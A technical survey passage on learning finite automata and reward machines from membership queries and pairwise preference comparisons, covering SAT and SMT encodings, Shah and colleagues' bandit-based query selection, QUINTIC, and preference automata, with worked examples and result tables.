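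The translation begins with a *prefix tree*, which has one node for every word in the data and every prefix of those words. Each branch carries a label, and words with the same beginning share a path. The tree is already an automaton that fits the data, but it has far too many states and assigns nothing to unseen words. To generalise, the learner must merge nodes into states.

Merging two states can force other merges. Heule and Verwer use a sample in which a, abaa and bb succeed while b and abb fail. If ab and b share a state, then reading another b from that state must lead to a single state, so abb and bb share a state too. But abb fails and bb succeeds, so ab and b cannot share a state.

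Choosing the merges is a kind of graph colouring. The solver gives each node one of k colours, where k is the number of states, and nodes with the same colour become the same state. Nodes that cannot share a state must have different colours, and the colours must also respect the knock-on merges. Heule and Verwer express this with three kinds of true-or-false variable:

- x(v, i) is true if word v ends in state i.
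- y(l, i, j) is true if label l leads from state i to state j.
- z(i) is true if state i accepts.

The table lists the constraints on them, where p is the parent of node v and l is the label on the branch from p to v.

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(v, 1) or x(v, 2) or … or x(v, k) | Every word ends in some state |
| x(v, i) ⇒ z(i), if v succeeds | A successful word ends in an accepting state |
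| x(v, i) ⇒ not z(i), if v fails | A failing word ends in a rejecting state |
| x(p, i) and x(v, j) ⇒ y(l, i, j) | The states of p and v determine a transition |
| y(l, i, j) ⇒ not y(l, i, h), for h ≠ j | A transition has only one target |
| x(w, j) and x(v, i) ⇒ (z(j) ⇒ z(i)), if the teacher prefers v to w | If the worse word succeeds, so does the better one |

Shah and colleagues add the last constraint. The solver needs a copy of it for every pair of states i and j, because the states where the two words end are not yet determined. A tie amounts to a preference in both directions, so it adds the constraint once each way, which forces the two verdicts to match. An "incomparable" answer adds no constraint.

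Heule and Verwer introduced the y and z variables to shorten the formula. Without these variables, the rule about merges forced by other merges has to refer to pairs of nodes, so its length grows with the square of the tree's size rather than in proportion to it. The z variables are also useful in preference learning because they represent the verdict on a word that nobody has judged, so a comparison can constrain two unjudged words.

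Finding a DFA of a given size that fits a set of verdicts is NP-complete, so the solver can take very long in bad cases. In Heule and Verwer's tests, however, the SAT method solved all 810 problems in a standard suite within about five minutes each. They concentrated on the harder problems, with DFAs of 16 to 21 states.

As in Neider and colleagues' method, the learner raises k until the formula has a solution. Heule and Verwer avoid some attempts by first looking for a large set of nodes that all conflict with one another. Each of these nodes needs its own state, so k can start at the size of the set.

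The solver can also waste effort on solutions that differ only in how the states are numbered. Swapping the numbers of two states gives a different solution to the formula but the same automaton, and when no solution exists, the solver may repeat the same failed search for each of the k! numberings. Heule and Verwer reduce this repetition by fixing the colours of the mutually conflicting nodes in advance. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) goes further by requiring states to be numbered in the order that a breadth-first (or depth-first) search from the start state reaches them.

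Consistent numbering is especially useful when a learner must produce several candidates, because each new solution is then a different automaton. The Python library *dfa_identify*, by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Lee and Shah, offers both methods and can list every smallest DFA consistent with a set of accepted and rejected words, according to its page in the Ecosyste.ms software directory.

### An instance with four words

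The following instance is this report's own and uses the a…ab machine. The teacher has said that the empty word fails and b succeeds. The teacher has also ranked the empty word above ba, and ba above bab. The prefix tree is a single path through the empty word, b, ba and bab.

**One state.** The empty word and b both end in state 1, which would have to reject and accept. There is no solution.

With two states, let the empty word end in state 1, which rejects. Then b must end in state 2, which accepts, so label b leads from state 1 to state 2. If ba ended in state 2, it would succeed while the empty word, which the teacher ranked higher, failed. The comparison constraint forbids this, so ba ends in state 1. Then bab ends in state 2 and succeeds, while the higher-ranked ba fails. This breaks the constraint for the other comparison, so there is again no solution.

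With three states, ba can end in a new state 3. That state must reject because the empty word is rejected and ranks above ba. The word bab must also be rejected, so b leads from state 3 either back to state 3 or to state 1. The solver has found the smallest size that fits the data.

Two states would have been enough without the comparisons. The two comparisons give the same information as two verdicts because they place ba and bab in a chain below a known failure, so both words must fail. If the teacher had instead ranked ba and bab above b, which is a known success, both would have had to succeed.

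The data don't constrain where a leads from state 1, where b leads from state 2 or where a leads from state 3. Each of these transitions has three possible targets, and b from state 3 has two, so 54 three-state automata fit the answers. No two accept the same set of words. One of the 54 is the a…ab machine, and the learner needs to ask more questions to find it.

### Choosing the next question

The number of possible questions is large even for short words. With two labels, there are 2,047 words of length at most 10, and so about 2.1 million possible membership and preference queries. Planning several questions ahead multiplies these choices at every step. Shah and colleagues therefore consider only a few questions at a time:

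1. The learner picks a small sample of the automata that still fit the answers. In their implementation, the sample has two.
2. It collects up to four words that separate the automata in the sample.
3. From these words, it selects the membership query that leaves the fewest candidates standing in the worst case, and the preference query that does the same.
4. It chooses between these two questions, asks one, and adds the answer to the formula.

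Suppose that the sample contains the a…ab machine and another of the 54 survivors, which accepts only the one-step words a and b. The two machines disagree on a and on ab. Labeling either word eliminates exactly one candidate. Comparing a with ab also eliminates at least one, unless the teacher calls the words incomparable. A label and a comparison therefore look equally useful here, so the learner should ask for whichever takes less effort to provide.

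For the last step, the learner scores a question after the fact by its *loss*:

loss = (cost of the question ÷ cost of the dearer kind) × (candidates left ÷ candidates before)

A lower loss is better. If a membership query costs four times as much as a comparison and each eliminates one of two candidates, the membership query has a loss of 1 × ½ = 0.5 and the comparison has a loss of ¼ × ½ = 0.125.

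The learner cannot compute a question's loss in advance, because the loss depends on the answer. Shah and colleagues treat choosing a question as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a player repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. Two rules, called experts in the bandit literature, each recommend a probability of picking each question. The *pessimistic* rule assumes the worst answer other than "incomparable", because counting that answer would make every comparison look worthless. The *historical* rule uses the average loss of past questions of the same kind, so it can shift towards membership queries when the teacher finds most pairs incomparable.

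Each rule converts its scores into probabilities with a softmax function. The learner picks a rule at random, favouring the one with the better record, and then draws a question using that rule's probabilities. It updates the records with EXP4, which guarantees that over time the learner will not do much worse than if it had always followed the better rule.

By this report's calculation, the loss can favor a useless comparison over a useful verdict. When a verdict costs four times as much as a comparison, a comparison that eliminates no candidates has a loss of ¼ × 1 = 0.25, which is better than the 0.5 for a verdict that eliminates half of them. This can happen at any cost ratio above two, so the historical rule may keep recommending comparisons that eliminate nothing.

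Shah and colleagues prove that the learner identifies the target with probability one after finitely many queries, provided that the target is among the candidates. Their proof requires only that the probability of asking a membership query that separates two remaining candidates has a positive minimum, which it does because the losses are bounded. The proof gives no upper bound on the number of queries. Since there are infinitely many DFAs, the learner also needs equivalence queries to know when it has reached enough states.

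Learners of this type and REMAP both find the target if the equivalence queries are exact, so they differ less than Hsiung and colleagues suggest by calling these learners approximate and REMAP the first exact one. REMAP's advantage is a polynomial bound on the number of queries it needs, which is possible because its teacher's answers are more informative.

### The robot task

In the main test with automata, a robot moves over coloured tiles. It already knows that it must avoid red tiles (lava) and reach a yellow one (a recharging point). It must also learn that after stepping on a blue tile (water), it has to visit a brown one (a dryer) before a yellow one. Shah and colleagues combine whatever rule it learns with the known one, so an error about drying off cannot lead the robot into lava.

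The teacher was a program that ranked words in a random order consistent with membership and marked about a tenth of pairs as incomparable. It refuted wrong automata with random words that they and the target classified differently. Shah and colleagues fixed the cost of a comparison at 1 and varied the cost of a membership query among 1, 2, 4 and 8.

As the cost of membership queries rose, the learner asked fewer of them but more questions overall. Each time the cost doubled, it added an average of 2.03 comparisons for every membership query it saved. This trade is worthwhile if answering a membership query takes the teacher more than about twice as much effort as making a comparison. On the same task, an implementation of L* needed 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries, not counting questions that the known rule could answer. At a cost of 4, the new learner could manage with fewer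 than 11 membership queries, though it asked more questions in total than L*.

Shah and colleagues also ran their method on a problem without automata, in which a car learns how long a passenger is willing to travel and how close to other cars they are comfortable being. The tradeoff was similar, with about 2.4 extra queries for each membership query avoided. At first, however, allowing comparisons sometimes increased the number of membership queries. The researchers attribute this partly to greedy selection, which can pass over a good membership query because it overlaps with a good preference query, and partly to settings tuned for burdensome membership queries.

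### The Tomita languages

The exchange rate was much less stable on the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages often used to test automaton learners. Here the teacher's preferences followed a sensible order instead of a random one. It always preferred successes to failures. Between two failures, it preferred the word that took longer to reach a sink or, if neither reached one, the word with the longer successful beginning. Between two successes, it preferred the word with more successful two-step continuations.

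The table gives averages over 20 runs in which a membership query cost eight times as much as a comparison. The cost columns, calculated for this report, count 8 for each membership query and 1 for each comparison. They leave out equivalence queries, whose number was the same with and without comparisons.

| Language | Membership queries, without comparisons | Membership queries, with comparisons | Comparisons | Cost without comparisons | Cost with comparisons |
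|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

On language 5, comparisons cut the total cost by more than half. On languages 4 and 7, they reduced the number of membership queries but raised the total cost, even at the cost ratio most favourable to comparisons. On language 7, the learner made about twelve comparisons for each membership query it avoided. When both kinds of question had the same cost, the learner asked more questions on all seven languages than it would have with membership queries alone.

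Shah and colleagues note that the number of comparisons rises steeply on languages 4 and 7 and varies widely between runs, so they see room to improve the bandit and the selection of words. The low loss assigned to useless comparisons probably contributes. Its effect would be largest at high cost ratios and on targets that are hard to separate, which is where the number of comparisons grew.

### Larger targets

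Two further tests increased the size of the target. In one, words were built from a single symbol, and a word was accepted if its length left a particular remainder when divided by k. The target automaton was a loop of k states, one of them accepting. When membership queries and comparisons had equal costs, going from 5 to 40 states raised the average number of membership queries from 2.2 to 18.7 and of comparisons from 1.2 to 7.8.

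This is modest growth for an automaton eight times as large, but the learner got much of its information from equivalence queries. Their number rose from 6.4 to 22.6, and at 40 states they outnumbered membership queries. Shah and colleagues observe that equivalence queries were highly informative on this task.

The other test extended Tomita language 4, which accepts words with no more than two consecutive 0s, to other limits. The automata had only 3 to 6 states, yet the number of questions grew much faster:

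| States | Membership queries, equal costs | Comparisons, equal costs | Membership queries, ratio 8 | Comparisons, ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 147.2 |
| 6 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 23.6 | 218.6 |

At six states, raising the cost ratio from 1 to 8 saved about nine membership queries but added 184 comparisons, or 21 for each query saved. A person who found answering a membership query eight times as tiring as making a comparison would therefore have been better off with a ratio of 1. In all these tests, programs answered the queries without error. Shah and colleagues test wrong answers separately.

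Recent work on temporal logic suggests that a learner can do without equivalence queries if it limits its candidates in advance. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) learn formulas in LTLf, a language for rules such as "every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery". Their learner lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the verdicts so far. It then looks for a trace on which its current guess and another candidate disagree, and asks for the verdict on that trace. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two. If no such trace exists, the learner discards the other candidate without asking anything. It stops when no remaining candidate differs from its guess.

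In tests with a simulated teacher, this method found all 36 targets, including some in the office grid used for reward machines, when it checked all rivals. In addition to ten initial traces, it needed 6.2 verdicts on average when it could query any trace, and 2.5 when it could query only traces possible in the environment. Listing the formulas once and filtering the list was also faster than using a SAT solver, taking 8.8 seconds instead of 22.4 for the largest targets.

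These numbers depend on knowing roughly how large the answer is, since Roy and Huang set the size limit one above the size of the true formula. LTLf also cannot express some DFAs, such as those with loops that count remainders. The teacher gives verdicts and, optionally, hints in ordinary language, but never compares two traces.

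## Comparisons of total reward: solver encodings and QUINTIC

One comparison of total reward reveals less about any single state than a class comparison or a verdict does, because it depends on every state along both words rather than only on the state where a word ends.

Suppose the learner already knew the diagram of the a…ab machine and lacked only the three outputs. Without discounting, a word's total is the number of visits to each state multiplied by that state's output. The word a visits start twice, while ba visits start, done and sink once each. If the teacher prefers ba to a, the learner can conclude that

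r(done) + r(sink) > r(start),

but not whether done or sink makes the difference. A tie between ab and ba is more useful. The word ab visits start twice and done once, so most of the visits cancel, leaving r(start) = r(sink).

If the diagram is known, each answer is a linear equation or inequality in the outputs, and linear programming can solve the whole set. But the learner also has to find the diagram. L* and REMAP find it by checking which words have equal outputs. With comparisons of total reward, the learner often cannot tell which outputs are equal until it knows which states the words pass through. One solution is to have a solver find the diagram and the outputs together. QUINTIC instead keeps the L* table and guesses the equalities that the comparisons do not settle.

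### Encoding a fixed set of comparisons

The encoding below infers a reward machine from return comparisons that have already been collected, when the teacher is no longer available. It gives the whole set to a solver, which no published system appears to do. The nearest batch method, *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), merges states, and it compares words by the goals they achieve rather than by their total reward. The encoding is therefore this report's own combination of known parts. It takes the transitions and runs from Corazza and colleagues, who fit machines to observed rewards, and the running totals from Hsiung and colleagues, who define them step by step for QUINTIC.

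For a fixed number of states n, two kinds of variable carry over from the SAT encoding for accept and reject: x(w, i), for word w ending in state i, and y(l, i, j), for label l leading from state i to state j. Numbers replace the accepting states, and running totals are new:

- r(i) is the output of state i, chosen from a finite set of allowed values.
- V(w) is the total reward along w, where w is any word in the data or any prefix of one.

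| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(empty word, 1) | Every run begins in state 1 |
| Exactly one of y(l, i, 1), …, y(l, i, n) | Each label leads from each state to one state |
| x(w, i) and y(l, i, j) ⇒ x(wl, j) | Runs follow the transitions |
| V(empty word) = r(1) | The total begins with the output of state 1 |
| x(wl, j) ⇒ V(wl) = V(w) + γᵏ r(j), where k is the length of wl | Each step adds its discounted output |
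| V(u) > V(w), if the teacher prefers u to w | A preference orders the totals |
| V(u) = V(w), if the teacher calls them equal | A tie equates the totals |

If γ is a known number, its powers are constants and all the arithmetic is linear. For a machine that assigns rewards to transitions, one variable for each pair of state and label replaces r(i), as in the encoding of Corazza and colleagues.

As before, the learner raises n from 1 until the solver finds a solution. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) mentions binary search as an alternative, which works because adding an unused state to a machine that fits gives a larger machine that also fits.

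The list of allowed outputs supplies information that comparisons alone cannot. If every output doubles, every total doubles and the teacher's ranking stays the same, so comparisons cannot fix the scale. Adding a constant c to every output adds c(k + 1) to the total of a word of length k, which can change the ranking of words of different lengths but not of words of the same length. If all trajectories in a data set have the same length, comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies either.

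Learning reward machines from an agent's policy avoids some of this difficulty by splitting the problem in two. Shehab and colleagues use a SAT solver to find the transitions and labels, and existing methods to find a reward function consistent with the policy. Return comparisons do not allow this split, because the totals are the only evidence about the transitions.

### Four comparisons on the a…ab machine

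This example is also the report's own. The allowed outputs are 0 and 1, there is no discount, and state 1 has output 0. A teacher who compares total rewards under the a…ab machine gives four answers: b is better than a, and b ties with ba, bb and bab.

With one state, a and b have the same total, which contradicts the first answer.

With two states, b must lead from state 1 to a state with output 1, and a must lead to one with output 0. So b leads to state 2 and a leads back to state 1. The ties with ba and bb mean that the last step of each earns no reward, so both labels lead from state 2 back to state 1. This is the wrong machine that L* and REMAP produced first, and it fits the first three answers. But it gives a second reward at the end of bab, for a total of 2 instead of 1, which contradicts the fourth answer.

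With three states, ba can end in a new state that pays nothing and from which b pays nothing. The solver succeeds, but the answers leave some transitions open:

- From start, a can lead to start or to the new state.
- From done, b can lead to either of the same two states.
- From the new state, b can also lead to either of them, and a can lead anywhere.

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 machines, including the a…ab machine. A fifth answer, that ab is better than a, removes the twelve in which a leads from start to the new state.

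The solver would actually find 48 solutions consistent with the original four answers, because "done" can be state 2 or state 3. Fixing the start state as state 1 still leaves (n − 1)! ways to number the other states, which is 5,040 for a machine with eight states. Shehab and colleagues include a constraint that removes some of these duplicates, and the breadth-first numbering described for DFAs removes them all when every state is reachable.

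### How the formula grows

The number of comparisons has little effect on the size of the formula. For example, 500 comparisons could involve 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps each, with few shared prefixes and nine labels that occur in them. With five states, the formula would have, by this report's count, 225 transition variables, about 500,000 variables for the state each prefix ends in, and 100,000 running totals. It would need about 2.5 million constraints just to make the runs follow the transitions, and 500 more for the comparisons.

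Solver encodings become harder to solve as the number of states grows, although a large formula is not necessarily a hard one. Smetsers, Fiterau-Brostean and Vaandrager (2018), in *Model Learning as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem*, encode DFAs, Mealy machines and register automata for an SMT solver. *Grammatical Inference as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem* (2017) reports that such encodings improved on the state of the art, but that learning time grew rapidly with the number of states. Return comparisons probably make the problem harder, because the solver also has to choose the rewards, which a trace would have supplied.

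The form of the constraints also affects performance. In *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata*, Ferreira, Batz and Silva (2026) compared two encodings of the problem of learning machines that may follow several paths at once and combine the weights along them. Their more structured encoding vastly outperformed one that wrote out the full calculation of each word's value. Running totals follow the same principle, since two trajectories with the same beginning share the totals for that part.

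Another way to reduce computation is to shorten the trajectories. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) describes *non-stuttering* machines, in which a label that leads into a state also keeps the machine in that state. Shehab and colleagues note that this property allows a learner to compress its traces. With return comparisons, removing a repeated label also removes any reward for the repetition, so the learner must be more careful. The a…ab machine in its Moore form lacks this property, since b leads into done and a second b leads out. If it stayed in done, it would give a reward of 1 again at every step. A machine that assigns rewards to transitions can avoid this by rewarding only the first b.

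Corazza and colleagues also save work when a new trace contradicts the current machine by first trying to keep the diagram and change only the outputs. They run the full search only if that fails. This shortcut suits return comparisons particularly well because the remaining problem is linear once the diagram is fixed.

### Adding a teacher to the solver loop

The batch encoding becomes an active learner if a teacher can refute incorrect machines that the solver produces. Ferreira and colleagues do this for weighted automata, using a teacher who gives the values of single words. They prove that the learned machine has as few states as possible. The learner tries a larger size only when the solver finds no solution at the current one, and the smallest correct machine fits every answer, so the learner never goes past that machine's size.

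They also show that the loop terminates if the weights come from a finite set, because there are then only finitely many machines of each size and each counterexample eliminates at least one. With infinitely many weights, the learner could in principle keep finding new machines of the same size forever, but their implementation still learned minimal automata over several infinite sets of weights. It was competitive with an existing algorithm on the problems both could handle, and it produced much smaller automata with fewer questions to the teacher.

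Both arguments carry over to return comparisons with a finite set of outputs, if the teacher refutes a machine by naming two words that it ranks wrongly. (This adaptation is the report's own.) The loop then ends with a smallest machine that ranks every pair correctly, which may not be the true machine. For example, a task with one label might give rewards of 1 and 2 alternately. Longer words then always have higher totals, as they do in a smaller machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step, so comparing totals cannot distinguish the two. Recovering the actual rewards requires the teacher to give some numerical information, as it does in QUINTIC.

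### Comparing last-step rewards

QUINTIC keeps REMAP's table of variables, where each variable stands for the output at the end of one word. To build a machine, the learner needs to know which variables are equal, but the teacher compares only the values of whole words. So Hsiung and colleagues derive a rule that turns comparisons of values into comparisons of last outputs.

For undiscounted sums, the derivation is short. Let u⁻ be the word u without its last label. The last output of u is the amount its total changes at the last step:

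r(u) = V(u) − V(u⁻).

Subtracting the same equation for another word w gives

r(u) − r(w) = [V(u) − V(w)] − [V(u⁻) − V(w⁻)].

The first bracket is u's lead over w at the end, and the second is its lead one step earlier. The teacher's answers give the sign of each lead but not its size, which is sometimes enough:

| One step earlier | At the end | Conclusion about the last outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Tie | Equal |
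| Tie | u ahead | u's is higher |
| u behind | Tie, or u ahead | u's is higher |
| Tie | u behind | w's is higher |
| u ahead | Tie, or u behind | w's is higher |
| u ahead | u still ahead | Undecided |
| u behind | u still behind | Undecided |

In the undecided cases, the lead may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. The learner can then compare u with u⁻ and w with w⁻. A word's last output is positive if the word beats its shortened version, 0 if they tie, and negative if it loses. These signs determine the order of the two last outputs unless both are positive or both are negative, in which case the rule leaves the pair undecided.

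It follows that if the only outputs are 0 and 1, comparing a word with the same word minus its last symbol amounts to a membership query. A win means that the last output is 1, and a tie means that it is 0. This observation is the report's own. It also holds for outputs of −1, 0 and 1, and for any other set with at most one positive and one negative value. The hard cases are tasks with several different output values of the same sign.

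Suppose, for example, that the possible outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The label c means that a robot has delivered coffee, and m means that it has delivered mail. The teacher ranks cm above m, m above c, and c above the empty word. The learner wants to know whether mail pays the same after coffee as it does alone. The word cm was ahead of m one step earlier, since c beats the empty word, and it is still ahead at the end. Both deliveries of mail also have positive rewards, so neither test decides the question. All three possibilities fit the answers:

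| Coffee | Mail alone | Mail after coffee | Totals for c, m and cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

### Four ways to value a word

QUINTIC supports four *valuations*, or ways of turning a machine's outputs into the value of a word. The learner sets the value of the empty word to 0 for the sums and to 1 for the product.

| Valuation | Value of a word | Possible outputs | Pairs left undecided |
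|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Total of the outputs | Rational numbers | Those on which both tests fail |
| Discounted sum | Total with each output multiplied by a power of γ | Rational numbers | The same, and more when the words differ in length |
| Product | All outputs multiplied together | Positive rational numbers | Those on which both tests fail |
| Class | The last output | Ordered classes | None |

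The rule for products is the same as for sums, with ratios instead of differences. The last output of a word u is V(u) ÷ V(u⁻), and u ranks above its shortened version u⁻ if this ratio exceeds 1.

Discounting makes it harder to tell whether two outputs are equal, because the last outputs of words with different lengths have different weights. On the a…ab machine with γ = 0.9, the last output of b is multiplied by 0.9 and that of ab by 0.81. Both outputs are positive, and the teacher prefers b, so 0.9 r(b) > 0.81 r(ab). If the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2, this inequality holds when the two outputs are equal, but also when r(b) = 2 and r(ab) = 1. Without discounting, b and ab tie, and so do the empty word and a, so the first test shows that the outputs are equal.

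The inequality can still be informative when the published rule leaves a pair undecided. If the teacher had preferred ab to b, r(ab) would have to be the higher output, because it would contribute more despite its smaller weight. QUINTIC's rule does not cover this case, but its solver keeps the original inequality and so cannot assign equal outputs.

### Guessing equalities and taking them back

When some pairs remain undecided, QUINTIC *conjectures* which ones are equal. It gives the comparisons to a MaxSMT solver, a MaxSAT solver that also handles arithmetic. The solver looks for outputs that satisfy every comparison and make as many undecided pairs as possible equal. More equal variables usually means more matching rows, and so fewer states. In the coffee and mail example, mail after coffee can give the same reward as mail alone (the first row of the table) or as coffee (the second row).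 It cannot match both, because mail alone gives a higher reward than coffee. The first two rows each make one undecided pair equal and the third makes none, so the solver could choose either of the first two.

Hsiung and colleagues also test a second objective, based on the table itself. It ranks closed and consistent tables first, tables that are only closed second, and tables that are not closed last. Within each group, tables with fewer states rank higher. When both objectives are active, this one takes priority.

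The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces equal variables with one representative and checks whether the table is closed and consistent.
2. If the table is not, it adds words, asks for more comparisons and makes a new conjecture that must agree with the earlier ones.
3. Once the table is closed and consistent, it reads off a diagram and looks for outputs that fit all the constraints.
4. It submits machines with that diagram to the teacher, one for each possible choice of outputs, until the teacher accepts one or no choice remains.
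5. If every machine fails, it withdraws the latest conjecture, adds the counterexamples and their prefixes to the table, and tries another.

Step 4 can require the teacher to check many machines, because QUINTIC exhausts the choices for a diagram before moving on, whereas REMAP submits one machine and then revises its table. However, each rejection adds a constraint on the total reward of a counterexample, which may eliminate many choices at once.

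On the a…ab machine without discounting, the learner needs no conjectures. It builds the same two-state machine as REMAP, and the teacher might again return bab, this time because the machine gives it a total of 2 instead of 1. Strong feedback gives the learner the correct total. When bab enters the table, the teacher rates it equal to ba, which already tied with b. Every step of bab after the first therefore has reward 0, so the total fixes the output of b at 1. In REMAP's run, the feedback on bab fixed the output 0 instead.

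A wrong conjecture can keep the learner running forever, because each expansion of the table can lead to another conjecture and another expansion. QUINTIC avoids this with *iterative deepening*. It limits the number of successive conjectures and tries every sequence within the limit. If none leads to the correct machine, it raises the limit by one and starts again. This repeats some work but guarantees that the learner eventually tries the right sequence.

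A conjecture may also fail even if it groups the words correctly. In the a…ab run, the first table puts the empty word, a, ba and bb in one group and b in another. This grouping is correct, since the first four words have output 0 and b has output 1, but the two-state machine is wrong because the table contains too few words. If this grouping had been a conjecture and the learner had banned it after the counterexample, the learner could never have reached the true machine. Hsiung and colleagues therefore exclude a failed conjecture only for tables with no more variables than the current one. Once all conjectures for that size have failed, the learner must enlarge the table.

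### Why the accepted machine is minimal

Hsiung and colleagues prove that QUINTIC returns a machine with as few states as possible. They observe that infinitely many tables would yield the target and that, in each of them, duplicate rows collapse into one state. Iterative deepening then reaches one of these tables by the shortest sequence of conjectures. The length of the sequence matters less than collapsing the rows, since a short sequence does not guarantee few states.

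This report adds a version of the argument that starts from the teacher's acceptance. An accepted machine gives every word the right value, so it also gives the right output at every step, because a word's last output follows from its value and the value one step earlier. Any two states of the machine come from different rows of the table, so if the solver has given different groups different numbers, some suffix produces different outputs after the two states. Those outputs are right, so no correct machine could merge the two states.

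The argument holds even when the learner guesses badly, provided that the teacher's check is exact. If the learner wrongly treats two equal outputs as different, the resulting machine is wrong for some word and the teacher rejects it. Learning then takes more time and questions.

### Tests on 25 machines

In the tests mentioned earlier, Hsiung and colleagues ran each variant 100 times on each of 25 targets. The tests covered all four valuations and both kinds of feedback, with the second solver objective on and off. The targets differed in their numbers of states and labels. Judging by their names, three were office tasks, one was a crafting task, and the rest were small test machines. The simulated teacher made no errors and checked equivalence by comparing the automata directly.

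QUINTIC learned every target, but for each one it needed, on average, at least as many preference queries as REMAP. One reason is that its tables are larger. The learner needs a variable for every prefix of a word to calculate the word's total, so adding a suffix to the table means adding all of that suffix's prefixes too. REMAP has no such requirement. Wrong conjectures add further words, and each new word requires more comparisons. The number of equivalence queries depended on the target, and the charts show only a handful per run.

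Solver time was the bigger drawback. On nontrivial targets, QUINTIC spent more time in the solver than REMAP under every valuation, including classes, where it has no equalities to guess. Discounted sums and products were hardest, and they usually left the most pairs undecided. Products also turn the constraints into polynomial inequalities, which require a slower kind of solver. Taking logarithms would make the constraints linear again, but the solver, Z3, does not support logarithms.

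With discounted sums, some targets produced more than 1,000 undecided pairs at once. The learner still typically made fewer than 50 conjectures in all, which suggests that maximizing equalities is a good heuristic. In the paper's charts, the hardest target took up to roughly 1,500 preference queries and 25 minutes of solver time, while the office and crafting tasks needed at most about 600 queries and several seconds. The number of queries is therefore a greater obstacle to using a human teacher on these tasks than the computing time.

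Weak feedback increased solver time but did not consistently increase the number of conjectures. Hsiung and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to exact values not always leaving fewer solutions. However, an exact value cannot leave more solutions than the exclusion of a wrong one, since knowing that a total is 1 implies that it is not 2. At best, the explanation covers cases where the two constraints leave equally many solutions, such as when only two totals are possible. Another possibility is that the two kinds of feedback lead the solver to try conjectures in a different order.

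The second objective affected solver time more than the kind of feedback did. It slightly reduced the number of variables, conjectures, undecided pairs and inequalities, but solving took longer with two objectives than with one.

Hsiung and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones it needed:

- **Without iterative deepening**, QUINTIC ran forever on some targets under products, adding words to the table without end. Under sums, discounted sums and classes, it still learned all 25.
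- **Without adding counterexamples to the table**, some targets, including the crafting task, became infeasible because the computer ran out of memory. The learner could still enlarge the table when it had ruled out every conjecture, but it did so by adding the shortest missing word, which was often irrelevant.

### The valuation has to be known

Hsiung and colleagues assume that the learner knows the algebraic form of the teacher's valuation (adding, discounting, multiplying or grading) and uses the same form itself, so QUINTIC does not infer it. QUINTIC also receives the list of possible outputs. The batch encoding likewise assumes that the form and the list of outputs are known.

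With discounting, the form includes γ, and a wrong value can distort the result. Suppose the teacher ignores delay but the learner uses γ = 0.9. On the a…ab machine, the teacher rates b, ab and aab equally. If the output for b is 1, the output for ab must be 1/0.9, or about 1.11, to offset the discount, and the output for aab must be about 1.23. If the only allowed outputs are 0 and 1, the solver finds no solution, which at least reveals the problem. If any rational number is allowed, each further delay requires a new output and therefore a new state, so the learner never finishes. Both failures depend on exact ties, so a data set containing only clear preferences might fit the wrong discount without revealing the error.

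The learner can use other valuations if it can calculate a word's value from the value so far and the next output. Hsiung and colleagues mention averages as another common way to value sequences, but QUINTIC's four valuations do not include them. Each added valuation needs its own rule for comparing last outputs. A person who ranks trajectories by overall impression may not follow any of these formulas. A probabilistic model of the answers can account for small departures from a formula, but it still requires one.

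## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons by merging states

The batch method mentioned earlier, from Hazhar Rahmani and Jie Fu's *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, needs no formula for the value of a word. The teacher may use any criterion that sorts trajectories into finitely many ranks and that a finite automaton can track, and may also say that two trajectories are incomparable. The learner asks no questions and builds an automaton from a fixed set of comparisons by merging states, without a solver.

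### Ranks instead of rewards

The target is a *preference automaton*, which Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, introduced for robot planning. It is a Moore machine whose outputs are ranks rather than numbers, together with a partial order on the ranks. To compare two words, one runs both through the automaton and looks at the ranks of the states where they end:

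- If the ranks are the same, the words are equally good.
- If one rank is above the other, the word with the higher rank is better.
- If neither rank is above the other, the words are incomparable.

When the order happens to put all the ranks on a single scale, this is class comparison, as in REMAP.

The standard example is a garden of tulips, daisies and orchids, which a bee robot pollinates for its owner, Bob. The robot has a small battery, cannot work in the rain and must stay put whenever it meets a bird, so it may not manage everything. Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

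- A: tulips first, then at least one other type.
- B: two types, starting with daisies or orchids.
- C: only tulips.
- D: nothing, only daisies or only orchids.

A is the best rank and D the worst. B and C are between them, and Bob does not rank B against C. The labels t, d and o mean that the robot has just pollinated tulips, daisies or orchids.

| State | Rank | Next on t | Next on d | Next on o |
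|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | D | only tulips | only daisies | only orchids |
| only tulips | C | only tulips | tulips first | tulips first |
| only daisies | D | others first | only daisies | others first |
| only orchids | D | others first | others first | only orchids |
| tulips first | A | tulips first | tulips first | tulips first |
| others first | B | others first | others first | others first |

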